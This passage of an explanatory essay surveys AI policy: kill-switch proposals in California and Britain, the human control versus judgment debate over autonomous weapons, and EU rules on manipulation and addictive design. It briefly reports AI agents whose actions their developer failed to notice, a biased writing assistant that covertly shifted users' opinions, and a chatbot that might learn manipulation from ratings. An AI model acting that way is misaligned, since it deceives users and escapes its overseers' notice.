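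The shutdown power alone would have done little in July, when OpenAI was able and willing to stop its agents but hadn't noticed what they were doing. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists other recommendations that address this problem more directly: independent testing, proof that developers can shut down their models, and reports of critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

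In Britain, members of both houses of Parliament have proposed amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. An amendment from the MP Alex Sobel would require data centres to install the means to shut down AI systems and to hold regular drills, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Operators could challenge an order in the High Court. In September Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords, arguing that the government had no clear authority to direct an emergency shutdown.

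The government refused, and a spokesperson said in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there wouldn't prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. That is true, but it isn't a reason to reject a power to stop a system running in a British data centre. A better objection is that the power leaves Britain relying on foreign providers. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, makes this point in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, though he supports the power. The American order of June illustrates his point, since it cut off British users' access to Anthropic's models without any decision by a British minister.

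### Control or judgment over weapons

No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. Governments have discussed one for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, and a group of experts was working towards the convention's review conference in November 2026. The group's draft text referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", using both "judgement" and "control" after states had argued over the two words. Members of the convention decide by consensus, so one state can hold up an agreement. A new protocol would bind only the states that accept it.

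Many states want a treaty to require meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) lists the elements of this control, based on the UN Secretary-General's 2024 summary of states' views. These states think people should know enough about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with the law of war, and be able to exercise the judgment that law requires. People should also be able to limit the weapon's targets, area and duration of operation, change its mission, and interrupt or deactivate it.

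The United States prefers the term "judgment" to "control". It argues that a focus on control "would obscure rather than clarify" the problem, because computers perform some functions better than people and no fixed level of human involvement suits every case. Its military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment by choosing a suitable weapon, place and time, even if she can't steer the weapon afterwards. Some munitions can't be recalled once launched, so a strict duty to keep every weapon interruptible might ban them even if the commander had chosen carefully.

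However good a commander's judgment before launch, she can't respond if a school bus later enters the target area unless she can call off the attack. Control is also not enough without judgment, as when an operator presses a fire button whenever a light comes on. A treaty could require human judgment in every attack, and a way to call off the attack whenever circumstances might change before the weapon strikes. That would still allow a short-range missile defence to work at machine speed, while limiting weapons that search a wide area for hours.

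### Steering and consent

The AI Act's ban on manipulation has applied since February 2025. Under Article 5, nobody may sell or use an AI system in the EU if:

1. it uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
2. its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
3. people therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made;
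4. this causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate clause bans exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation in harmful ways. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The harm threshold keeps the law from banning ordinary advertising, but it also leaves much covert steering outside the ban. The ban probably wouldn't cover the biased writing assistant, which changed people's opinions without most of them noticing. A shift of opinion on a social issue isn't obviously a significant harm, and it may not lead to any particular decision. A chatbot that persuaded a user to stop taking necessary medicine would easily meet the threshold. But a prosecutor might still have to argue about whether the word "purposefully" applies if the chatbot had learned its technique from users' ratings and nobody had planned it.

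Since August 2026, the AI Act has also required chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This label may do little to protect people from persuasion, since telling them what the chatbot is trying to achieve seems to work better.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets no such harm threshold for deceptive design. Article 25 forbids online platforms to design their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair free and informed choices. The ban doesn't apply to practices that consumer or privacy law already covers. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and Article 38 requires the largest to offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't use profiling.

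A court in Amsterdam has applied these rules to Facebook and Instagram. The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Meta made the unprofiled feed hard to find and returned people to the profiled one when they reopened the app. In October 2025 the court ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep it switched on once a Dutch user had chosen it. The order protects users' ability to withdraw, which consent requires. It can't restore what they wanted before they used the profiled feed, and it doesn't help people who never change the settings.

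Regulators and courts have begun to treat compulsive use as a fault in the product. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the DSA. It thought that TikTok had not properly assessed the harm these features might do, and that its screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss. If the final decision goes against TikTok, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The following month a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a young woman's lawsuit over the addictive design of their services. The verdict applies only to her case, but thousands of other plaintiffs have made similar claims.

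The Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act would update consumer law to deal with deceptive interfaces, addictive features and personalisation that exploits people's weaknesses. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026, and the European Parliament and member states would then have to agree on a text. They could go further than the DSA by requiring companies to leave endless scrolling and behavioural profiling off until a user asks for them. A company would then need a user's agreement before using what it had learned about when that user is vulnerable.
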